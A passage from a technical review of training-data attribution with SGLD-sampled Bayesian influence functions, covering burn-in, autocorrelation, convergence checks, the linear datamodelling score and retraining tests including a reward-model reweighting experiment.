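The size of this error follows from a simple model. Let Δ_i and Δ_j be the amounts by which the average losses on two examples rise between w* and the settled part of the chain, and suppose both approach their final level exponentially with a time constant of s steps. If the chain's length T is much greater than s, the rise adds approximately

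Δ_i Δ_j · s/(2T)

to the covariance. For a fixed query, Δ_j is the same for every training example. The error therefore favours the training examples whose losses rise most, whether or not they have anything to do with the query.

The error falls exponentially with the length of the burn-in, but only in proportion to 1/T as the chain gets longer. Discarding the first b steps multiplies both remaining rises by e^(−b/s). Suppose two unrelated losses each rise by four times their later standard deviation. In a chain of 10s steps, the transient gives them a correlation of about 0.4. Making the chain ten times longer lowers this to about 0.07, while discarding the first 3s steps of the original chain lowers it to about 0.002.

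A rise of this size is plausible in a large network. Under the gamma distribution used earlier to derive the local learning coefficient (LLC) estimator, the mean loss rises by √λ times its standard deviation, or 10 standard deviations when λ is 100. The ratio of the rise to the standard deviation is usually smaller for single examples, because their losses also vary along gradients that cancel in the mean.

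The early draws also understate any genuine covariance between the losses, because the weights have not yet spread out. A burn-in fixes both problems and adds little computation, because the algorithm need not compute the losses on the attribution and query sets until it starts recording.

### How many draws are independent

Successive draws are similar because each SGLD step moves the weights only slightly. In the analysis of step size, each step with full gradients multiplied u, the distance from the posterior mean, by 1 − εa/2 and added noise that was independent of the current position. Here a is the precision in that direction. Once the chain has settled, the correlation between successive draws, or autocorrelation, is therefore

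ρ = 1 − εa/2

and the correlation between draws k steps apart is ρ^k. Minibatch noise that does not depend on the weights leaves these correlations unchanged.

If u has variance V, the average of N successive draws has a variance of approximately

(V/N)(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …) = (V/N) · (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

An average of N independent draws would have variance V/N. The chain therefore takes (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) steps, or about 4/(εa), to provide as much information as one independent draw. The effective number of draws is N divided by this number of steps.

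The variance of u also takes time to build up. For a chain that starts at the posterior mean, the variance after t steps is V(1 − ρ^(2t)). The table shows the results of both formulas for the three-point example without localisation, where a = 3.

| ε | ρ | Steps per independent draw | Independent draws in 1,000 steps | Steps to reach 95% of the final variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 12 | 81 | 9 |
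| 0.01 | 0.985 | 132 | 8 | 99 |

The smaller step cuts the excess variance from 8% to under 1%, but a chain of the same length then contains about a tenth as much information.

The figures in the table are for averages of u. A covariance is an average of products of deviations, and these products lose their correlation about twice as fast. At ε = 0.01, the chain gives the equivalent of one independent draw every 66 steps for the part of a covariance that comes from the linear terms.

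Recording every step of such a slow chain wastes computation. At ε = 0.01, recording every twentieth step would cut the forward passes on the attribution and query sets by 95% and lose only about 3% of the information about the covariance. Kreer and colleagues' algorithm records every step, but they suggest that better covariance estimators could greatly reduce the number of forward passes. For slow chains, recording less often is a simple way to achieve this reduction.

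The effective number of draws also limits which influences the method can detect. When two losses are unrelated, their estimated correlation has a standard error of about 1/√N for N independent draws. With 400 draws, the standard error is 0.05, and the highest of 4,750 such correlations will typically be about 0.18 by chance. A short list of the most influential training examples can therefore include several that rank highly only by chance, especially if the true correlations are weak.

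### Relaxation times in the published experiments

The relaxation time, the number of steps after which the autocorrelation has fallen to about 37%, is 2/(εa). In a flat direction, only the pull toward w* brings the weights back, so a equals γ and the relaxation time is 2/(εγ).

The table applies this formula to the published settings of Kreer and colleagues. The last column gives the variance in a flat direction at the end of burn-in, as a share of its final value. These figures are calculated for plain SGLD.

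| Experiment | Relaxation time in steps | Draws per chain | Burn-in steps | Variance reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, Inception-v1 | 20 | 1,000 | 10 | 64% |
| Language, Pythia-2.8B | 357 | 1,000 | 100 | 43% |
| Scaling, Pythia models | 1,333 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Image retraining, ResNet-9 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Language retraining, Pythia-14M | 20 | 300 | 150 | 100% |

In the scaling experiment, the relaxation time is more than twice the length of a chain. By the last draw, the variance in a flat direction would have reached only 53% of its long-run value. Another language run had a relaxation time of 133 steps and used chains of 100 draws, also without burn-in.

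Slow movement is harmless in directions that don't affect any example's loss. But directions with curvature close to γ/nβ do contribute to the scores, and relax only twice as fast as flat ones. In the scaling experiment, their relaxation time would be 667 steps, still longer than the chain.

Kreer and colleagues used a preconditioned sampler, which changes these figures. If the preconditioner multiplies the step size for a weight by G, the relaxation time in a flat direction becomes 2/(εGγ). With a G of 10, the weight relaxes ten times as fast as in the table. The relaxation times in their runs therefore depend on gradient sizes, which the published settings do not include.

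Furman and Lau tested a preconditioner on a small network in which they multiplied the weights of one layer by a constant and divided those of the next by the same constant. This rescaling leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but plain SGLD would have needed a prohibitively small step size. With a preconditioner set by hand to match the rescaling, the LLC estimates stayed the same, up to statistical error, as the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude. In an ordinary network, the right preconditioner is unknown, and the sampler has to estimate it from the gradients.

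Kreer and colleagues call the settings for the scaling experiment fairly conservative because larger models gave interpretable results with fewer draws. This is weak evidence of convergence, since the strongest relationships can show up even in a noisy estimate. Short chains do not invalidate the experiment's timings. However, if accurate scores require much longer chains, the speed advantage over EK-FAC would be smaller unless the sampler recorded losses less often.

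### Longer burn-in for the local learning coefficient

Researchers who estimate the LLC usually discard much more of each chain. Hitchcock and Hoogland discarded 90% in their benchmark, and Carroll and colleagues discarded 2,500 of 4,000 steps for their regression transformers.

Hitchcock and colleagues used long burn-ins to estimate susceptibilities, which are also covariances. They discarded 9,728 of 10,240 steps for the transformer trained on grids of occupied sites, and 1,800 of 2,000 for a transformer that simulates colliding particles.

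Influence estimates do not need less burn-in than LLC estimates, despite this difference in practice. In the exponential model, including the transient lowers the average excess loss, and therefore the LLC estimate, by a fraction s/T, which is only 1% when T = 100s. In the earlier example, the same chain gave two unrelated losses a correlation of about 0.07, which could easily exceed the true correlation between the losses on a typical training example and a query.

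Some directions may not have settled even after a long burn-in. Carroll and colleagues used a step size of 0.00005 and a γ of 0.01, so the relaxation time in a flat direction is several million steps. With their nβ of 30, only directions with a curvature above about 0.8 would have reached 95% of their final variance by the end of burn-in. The loss can level off before the flatter directions settle, because it depends mostly on the steeper ones.

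### What several chains add

Separate chains can run in parallel, and because their noise is independent, the spread of their estimates measures the precision of the average. Hitchcock and colleagues used 12 chains for the grid transformer and 16 for the particle simulator, averaged the chains' estimates, and calculated a standard error from the spread. This accounts for autocorrelation automatically, because it treats each chain as a single measurement.

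Averaging over more chains reduces the random error in the estimated covariance but not the errors that all the chains share. If every chain starts at w* and includes samples from before it has converged, the estimate will be biased even with a hundred chains. The chains also share any error from the step size or the minibatch noise. Because they start from the same point, they are likely to miss the same distant regions of the posterior.

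Calculating the covariance separately in each chain also underestimates it when the chains are short. On average, the estimate is about 1 − 1/N times the true covariance, where N is the effective number of draws per chain. If 200 recorded draws were equivalent to only two independent ones, the estimate would average roughly half the true covariance. The standard error across chains would not reveal this bias, because all the chains share it.

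Pooling the draws largely avoids this error, but leaves the weighting problem when chains settle in separate basins.

Each chain also needs its own burn-in. Carroll and colleagues ran eight chains for a total of 32,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each, which left 12,000. A single chain of 32,000 steps with the same burn-in would have left 29,500, but there would have been no other chain to compare it with.

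### The CIFAR-10 sweep

Kreer and colleagues tested how much the sampler settings affected their results on ResNet-9. They tried all 40 combinations of:

- a burn-in of 0 or 100 steps;
- an nβ of 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000;
- a γ of 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 or 100,000.

For each combination, they computed influence scores for a tenth of the training images and calculated the linear datamodelling score (LDS). The LDS is the rank correlation between the losses predicted from these scores and the losses observed after retraining on random subsets of the data.

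Some chains diverged. With a burn-in of 100 steps, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) was stable across the other settings as long as the loss trace converged. This also held for different sizes of the subsets used for retraining. The finding is useful in practice because inspecting a loss trace doesn't require retraining a network. For language models, however, the LDS depended much more on the settings.

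The influence scores may have differed across the sweep. The ratio γ/nβ ranged from 0.33 to 1,000, so the quadratic approximation predicts very different amounts of damping. Either the rankings changed little over this range, or the LDS is insensitive to changes in them. Comparing the influence matrices directly would show which.

The result also does not fully apply to the main retraining experiment on ResNet-9, which used no burn-in. With a relaxation time of 20 steps, a flat direction takes about 29 steps to reach 95% of its final variance. Almost a third of each 100-draw chain would then fall within this transient period, although preconditioning may have shortened it.

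### Calibrating the sampler

Carroll and colleagues and Hitchcock and colleagues describe similar ways to choose the settings. Their methods combine into the following procedure:

1. Choose several checkpoints from different stages of training, and from different training runs if the study compares them.
2. Run short chains over a grid of step sizes and values of nβ and γ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.
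3. Plot the LLC estimate against the step size, and look for a plateau where changing the step size has little effect.
4. Inspect the loss traces. A good trace rises above the loss at w*, then levels off and fluctuates around a stable average.
5. Reject settings that produce large spikes, a continuing trend, strong autocorrelation or chains that level off at different losses.
6. If no setting works at every checkpoint, use more steps or larger minibatches and repeat the search.
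7. Run the full chains at every checkpoint and inspect their traces again.

The plateau comes from Carroll and colleagues, who ran 1,000 draws after 500 burn-in steps for each combination of step size and nβ. Among the settings on a plateau, they chose the largest nβ, to get as close as possible to the value recommended by theory, and then the largest step size, to keep the chains short. Hitchcock and colleagues swept all three settings and judged them mainly by the traces. They did not systematically test how much their susceptibilities depended on the settings, and relied partly on a retraining experiment that confirmed one of their predictions.

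The procedure needs some changes for attribution. Raising nβ changes the quantity being measured, so there is no general reason to choose the largest value. It makes more sense to set nβ and γ first, based on the desired damping and spread, and then calibrate the step size, burn-in and chain length. The plateau test should also use influence scores, since errors that cancel in the LLC may not cancel in a covariance. A suitable version would plot the scores for a few dozen pairs of examples against the step size.

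Any single setting is likely to be a compromise. Carroll and colleagues used the same one throughout to keep their estimates comparable, and accepted that the estimates at some checkpoints had not fully converged, most clearly at the final checkpoints of networks trained on small sets of problems.

### When a small drift matters

Carroll and colleagues also tested for trends that remained after burn-in, using the Geweke diagnostic. It compares the average of the first 10% of the kept draws with that of the last 50%, and divides the difference by its standard error. Values between −2 and 2 usually indicate an adequate burn-in. Most of their chains had values well outside this range.

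They considered the Geweke diagnostic too sensitive to tiny trends, so they divided the difference in mean loss between the early and late parts of the chain by the overall average loss instead of the standard error. The result was below 1% for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22, and they therefore disregarded the Geweke values. This is reasonable when estimating an average, but not when estimating a covariance, which depends on the size of the fluctuations and not on the size of the loss.

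Suppose two unrelated losses average 2.0 and fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.01. If both drift steadily upward and the percentage difference is 1%, the drift alone gives them a correlation of about 0.4. A convergence check for attribution should therefore compare the drift with the standard deviation of the loss, and repeat the comparison for individual examples.

### Checking the influence matrix

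The Gelman–Rubin statistic, usually written R̂, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Let W be the average variance within a chain and B the variance of the chain averages. For long chains,

R̂ ≈ √(1 + B/W)

A value close to 1 means that the chains have similar averages. Carroll and colleagues used this statistic and give 1.1 or 1.2 as the usual upper limit.

The basic version of R̂ can fail to detect that chains are still in their initial transient. If four chains all rise steadily from a loss of 1.0 to 2.0 with little noise, their averages are nearly equal, so R̂ is about 1 although none of the chains has settled. Splitting each chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains reveals the problem. The first halves average 1.25 and the second halves 1.75, which raises R̂ to about 2.

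The losses on individual examples are a more informative check of convergence than the mean training loss, which can be stable while the network slowly gets better at lemons and worse at oranges. Such a trend would distort the covariance between their losses.

The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would give an average as precise as the one from the recorded draws. It is calculated like the effective number of draws above, but with autocorrelations measured from the trace. For an influence score, the relevant trace is the product of the two losses' deviations from their averages. Dividing the standard deviation of these products by the square root of their effective sample size gives an approximate standard error for the covariance. Both estimates are unreliable when the chain is shorter than a few relaxation times, because the trace is then too short to measure its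 slowest fluctuations.

The most direct check is to compute the influence matrix twice, using separate groups of chains, and compare the rankings of training examples for each query. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of r and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 2r/(1 + r). For example, an r of 0.6 gives a reliability of 0.75, so sampling error still causes a quarter of the variance in the averaged scores.

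Separate groups of chains can agree simply because they contain the same transient. Comparing the early and late halves of the kept draws would help to detect this, as would doubling the burn-in and checking whether the rankings change.

The published checks are less extensive. Carroll and colleagues show loss traces and report the percentage differences, but give no R̂ values. Hitchcock and colleagues rely on traces and standard errors across chains. Neither study reports effective sample sizes.

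Kreer and colleagues show loss traces for their sweeps but report neither R̂ nor effective sample sizes for their influence estimates. They repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment five times with different random seeds, retraining the networks each time, so the variation between repetitions combines differences in training with sampling error.

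## Tests against retraining and other attribution methods

Separate groups of chains can agree on an influence matrix that still fails to predict what happens in training. Researchers therefore check the scores by changing the training data, retraining the network and comparing the outcome with the prediction. Deleting one example at a time is a poor test because random variation between training runs usually hides the effect, so most evaluations remove many examples at once.

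### The linear datamodelling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodelling score (LDS) as a common benchmark for attribution methods. For a single query, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction of the examples.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its loss on the query.
3. Predict the loss for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
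4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and recorded losses.

A method's LDS is the average of this correlation over all queries. An LDS of 1 means the method orders the subsets correctly for every query. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained networks were enough for a stable average.

Adding up the scores assumes that the effects of examples are additive. A derivative justifies this for small changes to the data weights, but the subsets in an LDS test often leave out half of the data or more. A low LDS can therefore come from the linear approximation as well as from inaccurate scores.

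If the true effects were additive, the LDS would have a simple link to the accuracy of individual scores. Let a_i be the true effect of example i and b_i the estimated one. Over random subsets of a fixed size, the covariance between the sum of the a_i and the sum of the b_i is proportional to

Σ_i (a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄)

where the bars denote averages over the examples. The two sums are therefore correlated exactly as strongly as the two lists of scores.

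Randomness in training lowers the LDS further. Suppose the choice of subset accounts for a quarter of the variance in a query's loss between retrained networks. Even perfect scores would then reach a correlation of only √0.25 = 0.5. Training four networks per subset and averaging their losses would raise this limit to about 0.76. An LDS of 0.2 can therefore result from poor scores or noisy retraining, so comparing several methods on the same retrained networks is more informative than the absolute value.

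### Ranking subsets or ranking queries

The formula that Kreer and colleagues print for the LDS differs from the original. Let φ_j(D_k) be the loss on query j after training on subset D_k, and let P_jk be the predicted loss. With q queries and K subsets, the two versions are

Original: (1/q) Σ_j ρ_k(φ_j(D_k), P_jk)

Kreer and colleagues: (1/K) Σ_k ρ_j(φ_j(D_k), P_jk)

The subscript on the rank correlation ρ shows which items are ranked. The original version ranks the subsets for each query, while the version in Kreer and colleagues ranks the queries for each subset.

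The results can be completely different. The table shows made-up losses and predictions for three queries and three subsets.

| Query | Loss, subset 1 | Loss, subset 2 | Loss, subset 3 | Predicted, subset 1 | Predicted, subset 2 | Predicted, subset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| B | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.05 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| C | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.10 | −0.60 | −0.40 | −0.50 |

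The predictions rank the subsets correctly for every query, so the original LDS is 1, but they rank the queries in reverse order within every subset, so the other version gives −1. The queries are reversed because the predictions are sums of influences and leave out how hard each query was to begin with, and in this example the hardest query also gains the most from training.

The opposite error is also possible. A method could give every training example the same score for a given query, with higher scores for harder queries. These scores would contain no information about which training examples matter, but the printed formula would give the method a value close to 1 because hard queries tend to stay hard whichever subset the network trains on.

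Kreer and colleagues describe the average in words the same way as in the formula, so the difference may be intentional. However, the standard deviations reported with the LDS in their language-model test, which lie between 0.11 and 0.13, suggest that their code used the original definition. A rank correlation over 100 subsets has a sampling error of about 0.10, so this spread is plausible if each correlation is computed across the subsets for one query. Correlations computed across the 256 queries for each subset would probably vary less, because the order of the queries would change little between subsets. This evidence is indirect, since the paper does not state which values the standard deviations describe.

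### Retraining image classifiers

For the main test, Kreer and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 with two million weights on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images. They chose an attribution set from these images, scored it against all 10,000 test images, and trained 100 networks from scratch on random subsets of it. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds and varied the size of the attribution set.

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) and EK-FAC had about the same LDS. The BIF scored slightly higher on small attribution sets and slightly lower on large ones, where the difference was within the margin of error. Both consistently scored higher than gradient similarity and TRAK, a method based on compressed gradients. Every method scored higher when the attribution set was small.

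The BIF's lead on small sets might come from its sensitivity to the higher-order shape of the loss. Kreer and colleagues call this explanation tempting, but say that errors in the Kronecker approximation or a more mundane difference could also be responsible. One such difference is the damping, which was far weaker for EK-FAC.

The short retraining also limits what this result shows. The scored network trained for eight epochs (passes through the data), but the retrained networks trained for one. With minibatches of 1,024 images, eight epochs on the full set take about 370 updates, while one epoch on 70% of it takes about 33. The smallest subsets in the sweep of sampler settings contained 475 images, less than one minibatch. Going by these settings, the retrained networks had barely begun to learn from the subsets, especially in the small-data tests where the BIF did best. An image's influence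 at that stage may differ from its influence on a fully trained network.

The LDS also varied widely between seeds, although the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity gave consistent results within each seed. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general fail to capture the true effects of individual examples.

Random variation in retraining is another possible cause. All 10,000 queries share the same 100 retrained networks, so if a few networks train badly, their losses rise on most queries at once, and averaging over queries does not remove the error. Since the methods' results rise and fall together, comparing the methods within each seed would be more precise than comparing their separate averages.

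### How fair is the comparison with TRAK?

TRAK approximates a network by a model that is linear in the weights. It compresses each example's gradient with a random projection, then corrects for curvature in the compressed space. It normally averages its scores over several networks trained on random subsets of the data.

Kreer and colleagues used only one network for TRAK, to match the setup for the BIF and EK-FAC. They say that more networks might improve its scores and that they included it mainly as a reference. In Park and colleagues' benchmark, which also used ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, TRAK predicted the results of retraining much better than earlier versions of the influence function did. With only a handful of networks, it could match methods that fit their scores to thousands of retrained networks. That benchmark did not include EK-FAC or the BIF, so it does not show which of the three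 is best when each runs as intended.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's approximations separately. Treating the network as linear causes substantial error, but the resulting scores still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. If the projection has too few dimensions, TRAK may not identify influential examples reliably. The formal results apply to models with fewer weights than training examples, whereas ResNet-9 has about 40 times as many weights as there were training images.

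Kreer and colleagues also compared the BIF and EK-FAC by eye on ImageNet. For three of the four query images they show, both methods ranked the same training image as the most influential. This agreement gives some reassurance about the implementation but is weak evidence of accuracy, because both methods tend to rank images that look like the query highly. Park and colleagues warn that visual similarity does not fully capture influence on a model.

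### Fine-tuning a language model

The BIF did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a partly trained Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text, using 4,096 sequences of 1,024 tokens as the attribution set and 256 other sequences as queries. They fine-tuned 100 more copies on random halves of the attribution set.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
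| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF's score of 0.110 is the best from a wide search over sampler settings. Choosing settings by the same score that is then reported tends to inflate it, so 0.110 is, if anything, too high. Even so, the BIF predicted retraining about half as well as EK-FAC, and less well than a method that does not use curvature.

Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling practice. They say that how step size, temperature and localisation interact in language models is still poorly understood, and they expect better samplers to close the gap.

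Sampling error could explain all of it. If scores from two separate groups of chains correlated at only 0.25, noise would have halved the LDS, and perfect sampling would raise it to about 0.22. Kreer and colleagues do not report this correlation, which would be easy to compute because it requires no further fine-tuning.

The result also has other possible explanations. Half of the attribution set is 2,048 sequences, so one pass at a batch size of 256 takes only eight updates. Over so few updates, a training sequence's effect depends mostly on how well its gradient aligns with the query's, which might explain why gradient similarity came close to EK-FAC. A posterior average, by contrast, describes weights that have had time to settle.

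But short fine-tuning alone does not easily explain why the BIF did worse than gradient similarity. Under the quadratic approximation, the two methods are nearly equivalent in every direction whose curvature is well below γ/nβ, which was 62.5. An accurate chain over all the weights should therefore have scored closer to gradient similarity's 0.198, unless the steepest directions or higher-order terms changed the ranking.

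Another difference is that Kreer and colleagues sampled only the attention weights, whereas fine-tuning updated the whole network. Sampling all the weights would test this explanation.

### Influence at different stages of training

The LDS tests one set of scores against networks at the end of training. Lee and colleagues studied how influence changes during training. They predicted that it can change sign, and that it can peak when a network moves from one stage of learning to the next.

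The prediction comes from the law of total covariance. Suppose the posterior is split between two regions, U and V, with probabilities π_U and π_V. The average losses on examples i and j are μ_i and μ_j in each region. The split then adds

π_U π_V (μ_i,U − μ_i,V)(μ_j,U − μ_j,V)

to the covariance. If moving from U to V lowers the two losses by 1.0 and 0.8, this term is 0.2 when the regions are equally likely, but only 0.07 when one has a probability of 0.9. If the move lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative. The effect is greatest for the examples whose losses change most in the transition.

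Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early in training, the dog example helped the network with the sparrow, since both are animals. When the network began to separate mammals from birds, the same example became harmful. Influence peaked when the network started to represent a new distinction.

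Retraining the network without one example changed its losses throughout training in a pattern similar to the BIF and to an influence formula derived for this network. In another experiment, removing an example for a short period changed the loss more when the example's influence was at its peak than at other times.

These results are good evidence that influence depends on the stage of training and that sampled scores can track this dependence in a simple network. They are weaker evidence about why the peaks occur. Lee and colleagues found similar changes with the damped classical influence function, which uses the curvature at a single point and so involves no movement between regions. The peaks therefore do not show that the chains were moving between two stages of learning, and a localised chain may never leave the neighbourhood of its checkpoint.

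The network was also unusually easy to test, because its dataset was small enough for one example to have a clear effect.

### Retraining a reward model

Wang and colleagues ran the largest retraining test of SGLD-based scores, on a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses and learns from pairs in which one response is marked as better. These models often favour long or heavily formatted responses. Wang and colleagues used patterning to reduce this bias. Patterning turns susceptibilities into new weights for the training data.

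The experiment started from Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, and used 74,508 training pairs. The observables were the model's losses on three parts of the RM-Bench test. The longer or more formatted response is the better one in the Easy part and the worse one in the Hard part, while the Normal part compares responses in the same style. The aim was to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard.

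The table shows accuracy in percent before and after reweighting, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate test. The changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Test | Original data | Reweighted data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | −14.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | −1.5 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | +14.2 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | −0.4 |
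| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | −1.4 |

The large changes on Easy and Hard were in the intended direction and several times the variation between runs. The small change on Normal was in the wrong direction. The model relied less on style but did not become more accurate overall. RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main evaluation, and Wang and colleagues also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target, so neither test is fully independent.

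### The sampler and the controls

Wang and colleagues estimated the susceptibilities by running four chains with RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD. They recorded 100 draws per chain, with 30 steps between draws. The step size was 10⁻⁷, nβ was 300, γ was 50,000 and the minibatch size was 16. The sampling took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs.

The ratio γ/nβ was therefore about 167, compared with at most 100 in the main experiments of Kreer and colleagues. With this much damping, the leading term of the scores is close to gradient similarity except in the steepest directions. Retraining with weights computed from gradient similarity would show whether the sampling was worth the computation.

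Wang and colleagues compared their weights with weights based only on response length. Reweighting by length overshot the target, leaving the model more accurate on Hard than on Easy, and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 much more than their weights did. The susceptibilities therefore contained useful information beyond length.

A second check concerned a harmful side effect. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. In the Easy part, the model's accuracy on these questions fell by 44.1 points. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which the worse response was a refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained the model, the drop shrank to 13.3 points, while the gain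 on Hard stayed about the same.

They also tried a finer target with 15 observables, one for each combination of difficulty and subject. Now that these harmless questions had their own observables, the calculation no longer singled out the refusal pairs, and accuracy on the questions fell by only 1.7 points. The gain on Hard was smaller, at 10.2 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 was larger, at 4.3. This is some of the best evidence that the scores contain real information about an identifiable group of training examples.

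### What the reward model shows about individual scores

As in other patterning experiments, the reweighting could succeed without accurate individual scores. Suppose the sampling errors are independent across pairs and ten times as large as the true variation between pairs. About 99% of the variance in the scores would then be noise. But the errors would largely cancel over 74,508 pairs, and the intended effect of the reweighting would still be about 27 times as large as the random effect of the errors.

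In practice, the errors cancel less than in this calculation, because all the scores come from the same 400 draws and their errors are not independent. Even so, a successful reweighting is only weak evidence that the highest-scoring pair for a given query is the most influential.

The changes to the weights were also too large for a derivative to predict their effects reliably. The changes had a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3% of the weights were negative. For pairs with negative weights, Wang and colleagues swapped the better and worse responses. They regard the linear theory as giving a direction for the change, and its success with changes this large as an empirical finding.

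Wang and colleagues also applied the weights to other models. Accuracy on Hard rose by 16.0 points for the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points for the one with 27 billion. It rose by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, for Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to a different family. The weights therefore seem to reflect properties of the data that matter for related models. Explaining one particular network would require knowing what is specific to it, which this test does not measure.

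### Evaluations by other groups

Closely connected researchers ran the retraining tests of SGLD-based scores described above. Maxwell Adam and Jesse Hoogland worked on both studies, by Kreer and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues. George Wang and Daniel Murfet, who worked on the reward model, wrote *Structural Inference* with Hoogland. Such overlap is common in a new field, but it makes tests by other groups especially valuable.

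In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) describe a design that such a test could use. They choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and remove every training example that contains it. They then train one language model on all the data and another on the reduced data. If only the first model learns the property, that model must have learned it from the removed examples, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

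The test compared gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar (another method based on compressed gradients) on GPT-2-style models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The examples these methods ranked as influential were relevant on average, but did not always contain the property itself. The proportion that did varied with the property, model size and method.

This design tests the ranking of individual examples more directly than the LDS does, but the comparison did not include the BIF. Sindlinger and colleagues scored five million sentences per model, so adding the BIF with 400 draws would take two billion forward passes per model for the training sentences alone.

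### Does retraining resemble posterior sampling?

Even a perfect estimate of the BIF describes a posterior, while the LDS uses networks trained by an optimiser. Kreer and colleagues expect the BIF to do well on the LDS if training with stochastic gradients approximates Bayesian inference. They cite Mandt and colleagues (2017) and *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* by Mingard and colleagues (2021) for this hypothesis.

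Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed distributional training data attribution in 2025 to predict how the whole distribution of trained networks changes when the training data change. Kreer and colleagues describe the BIF as a special case that uses a posterior as the distribution and measures the shift in an average. The framework also allows other distributions, including the one produced by repeating ordinary training with different seeds.

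The choice matters in the three-point example. If ordinary SGD trains the weight on one randomly chosen point at a time with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight ends up fluctuating around 2 with a variance of 0.14, compared with 1/3 under the posterior. Copying the whole dataset many times would narrow the posterior but would not reduce the variance under SGD, which depends on the learning rate and the spread of the points.

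The table compares the derivative of the average query loss under the two distributions. For SGD, a data point's weight multiplies its gradient.

| Training point | Posterior | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.722 | −0.619 |
| 2 | −0.056 | −0.022 |
| 0 | +0.611 | +0.715 |

Both distributions have the same mean, so the classical influences of −0.667, 0 and +0.667 make up most of each value. The rest comes from changes in the spread. Giving the point 4 more weight narrows the posterior but widens the SGD distribution, because the gradients from this distant point become larger and noisier. The BIF's correction to the classical influence therefore has the wrong sign for the points 4 and 0.

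This suggests that the BIF can predict retraining fairly well even if SGD does not sample from the posterior, as long as the classical term dominates. But the higher-order terms can only give an advantage if changes to the training data affect the posterior and the distribution of SGD-trained networks in similar ways. Retraining a neural network from different random weights also adds variation that a posterior around one trained network does not contain.

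Nguyen and colleagues found that random variation between training runs also tends to be a greater problem in larger models. On handwritten digits, with the initial weights fixed, the average p-value for the effect of removing one example was 0.025 for a two-layer convolutional network and 0.786 for a vision transformer.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether averaging helps. For the two-layer network on handwritten digits, they averaged classical influence and gradient similarity over 50 sets of weights from ten training runs. None of these averages correlated with the average leave-one-out effect, but they did correlate with the effect of taking one more training step on the example. They conclude that these methods measure a local change to the network, while retraining produces a more global one. They did not test the BIF, but it is also a local measure when the posterior stays near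 the trained weights.

Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of training and test examples with consistent effects across training runs. The methods were fairly good at predicting which pairs these were, except for a version of gradient similarity that ignores gradient length. They recommend evaluating attribution on such pairs. Doing this for the BIF would reduce the noise in the comparison, but the results would cover only a small share of all pairs.

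Another experiment could separate sampling error from the mismatch between the posterior and retraining. It would run new chains on each random subset, calculate the average query loss for each, and compute the LDS against these averages instead of the losses of retrained networks. A high score would show that the original chains correctly predict how the posterior responds to changes in the data. If Pythia-14M scored high on this test but still scored 0.110 against fine-tuned networks, sampling error would not be the main reason for the lower score.
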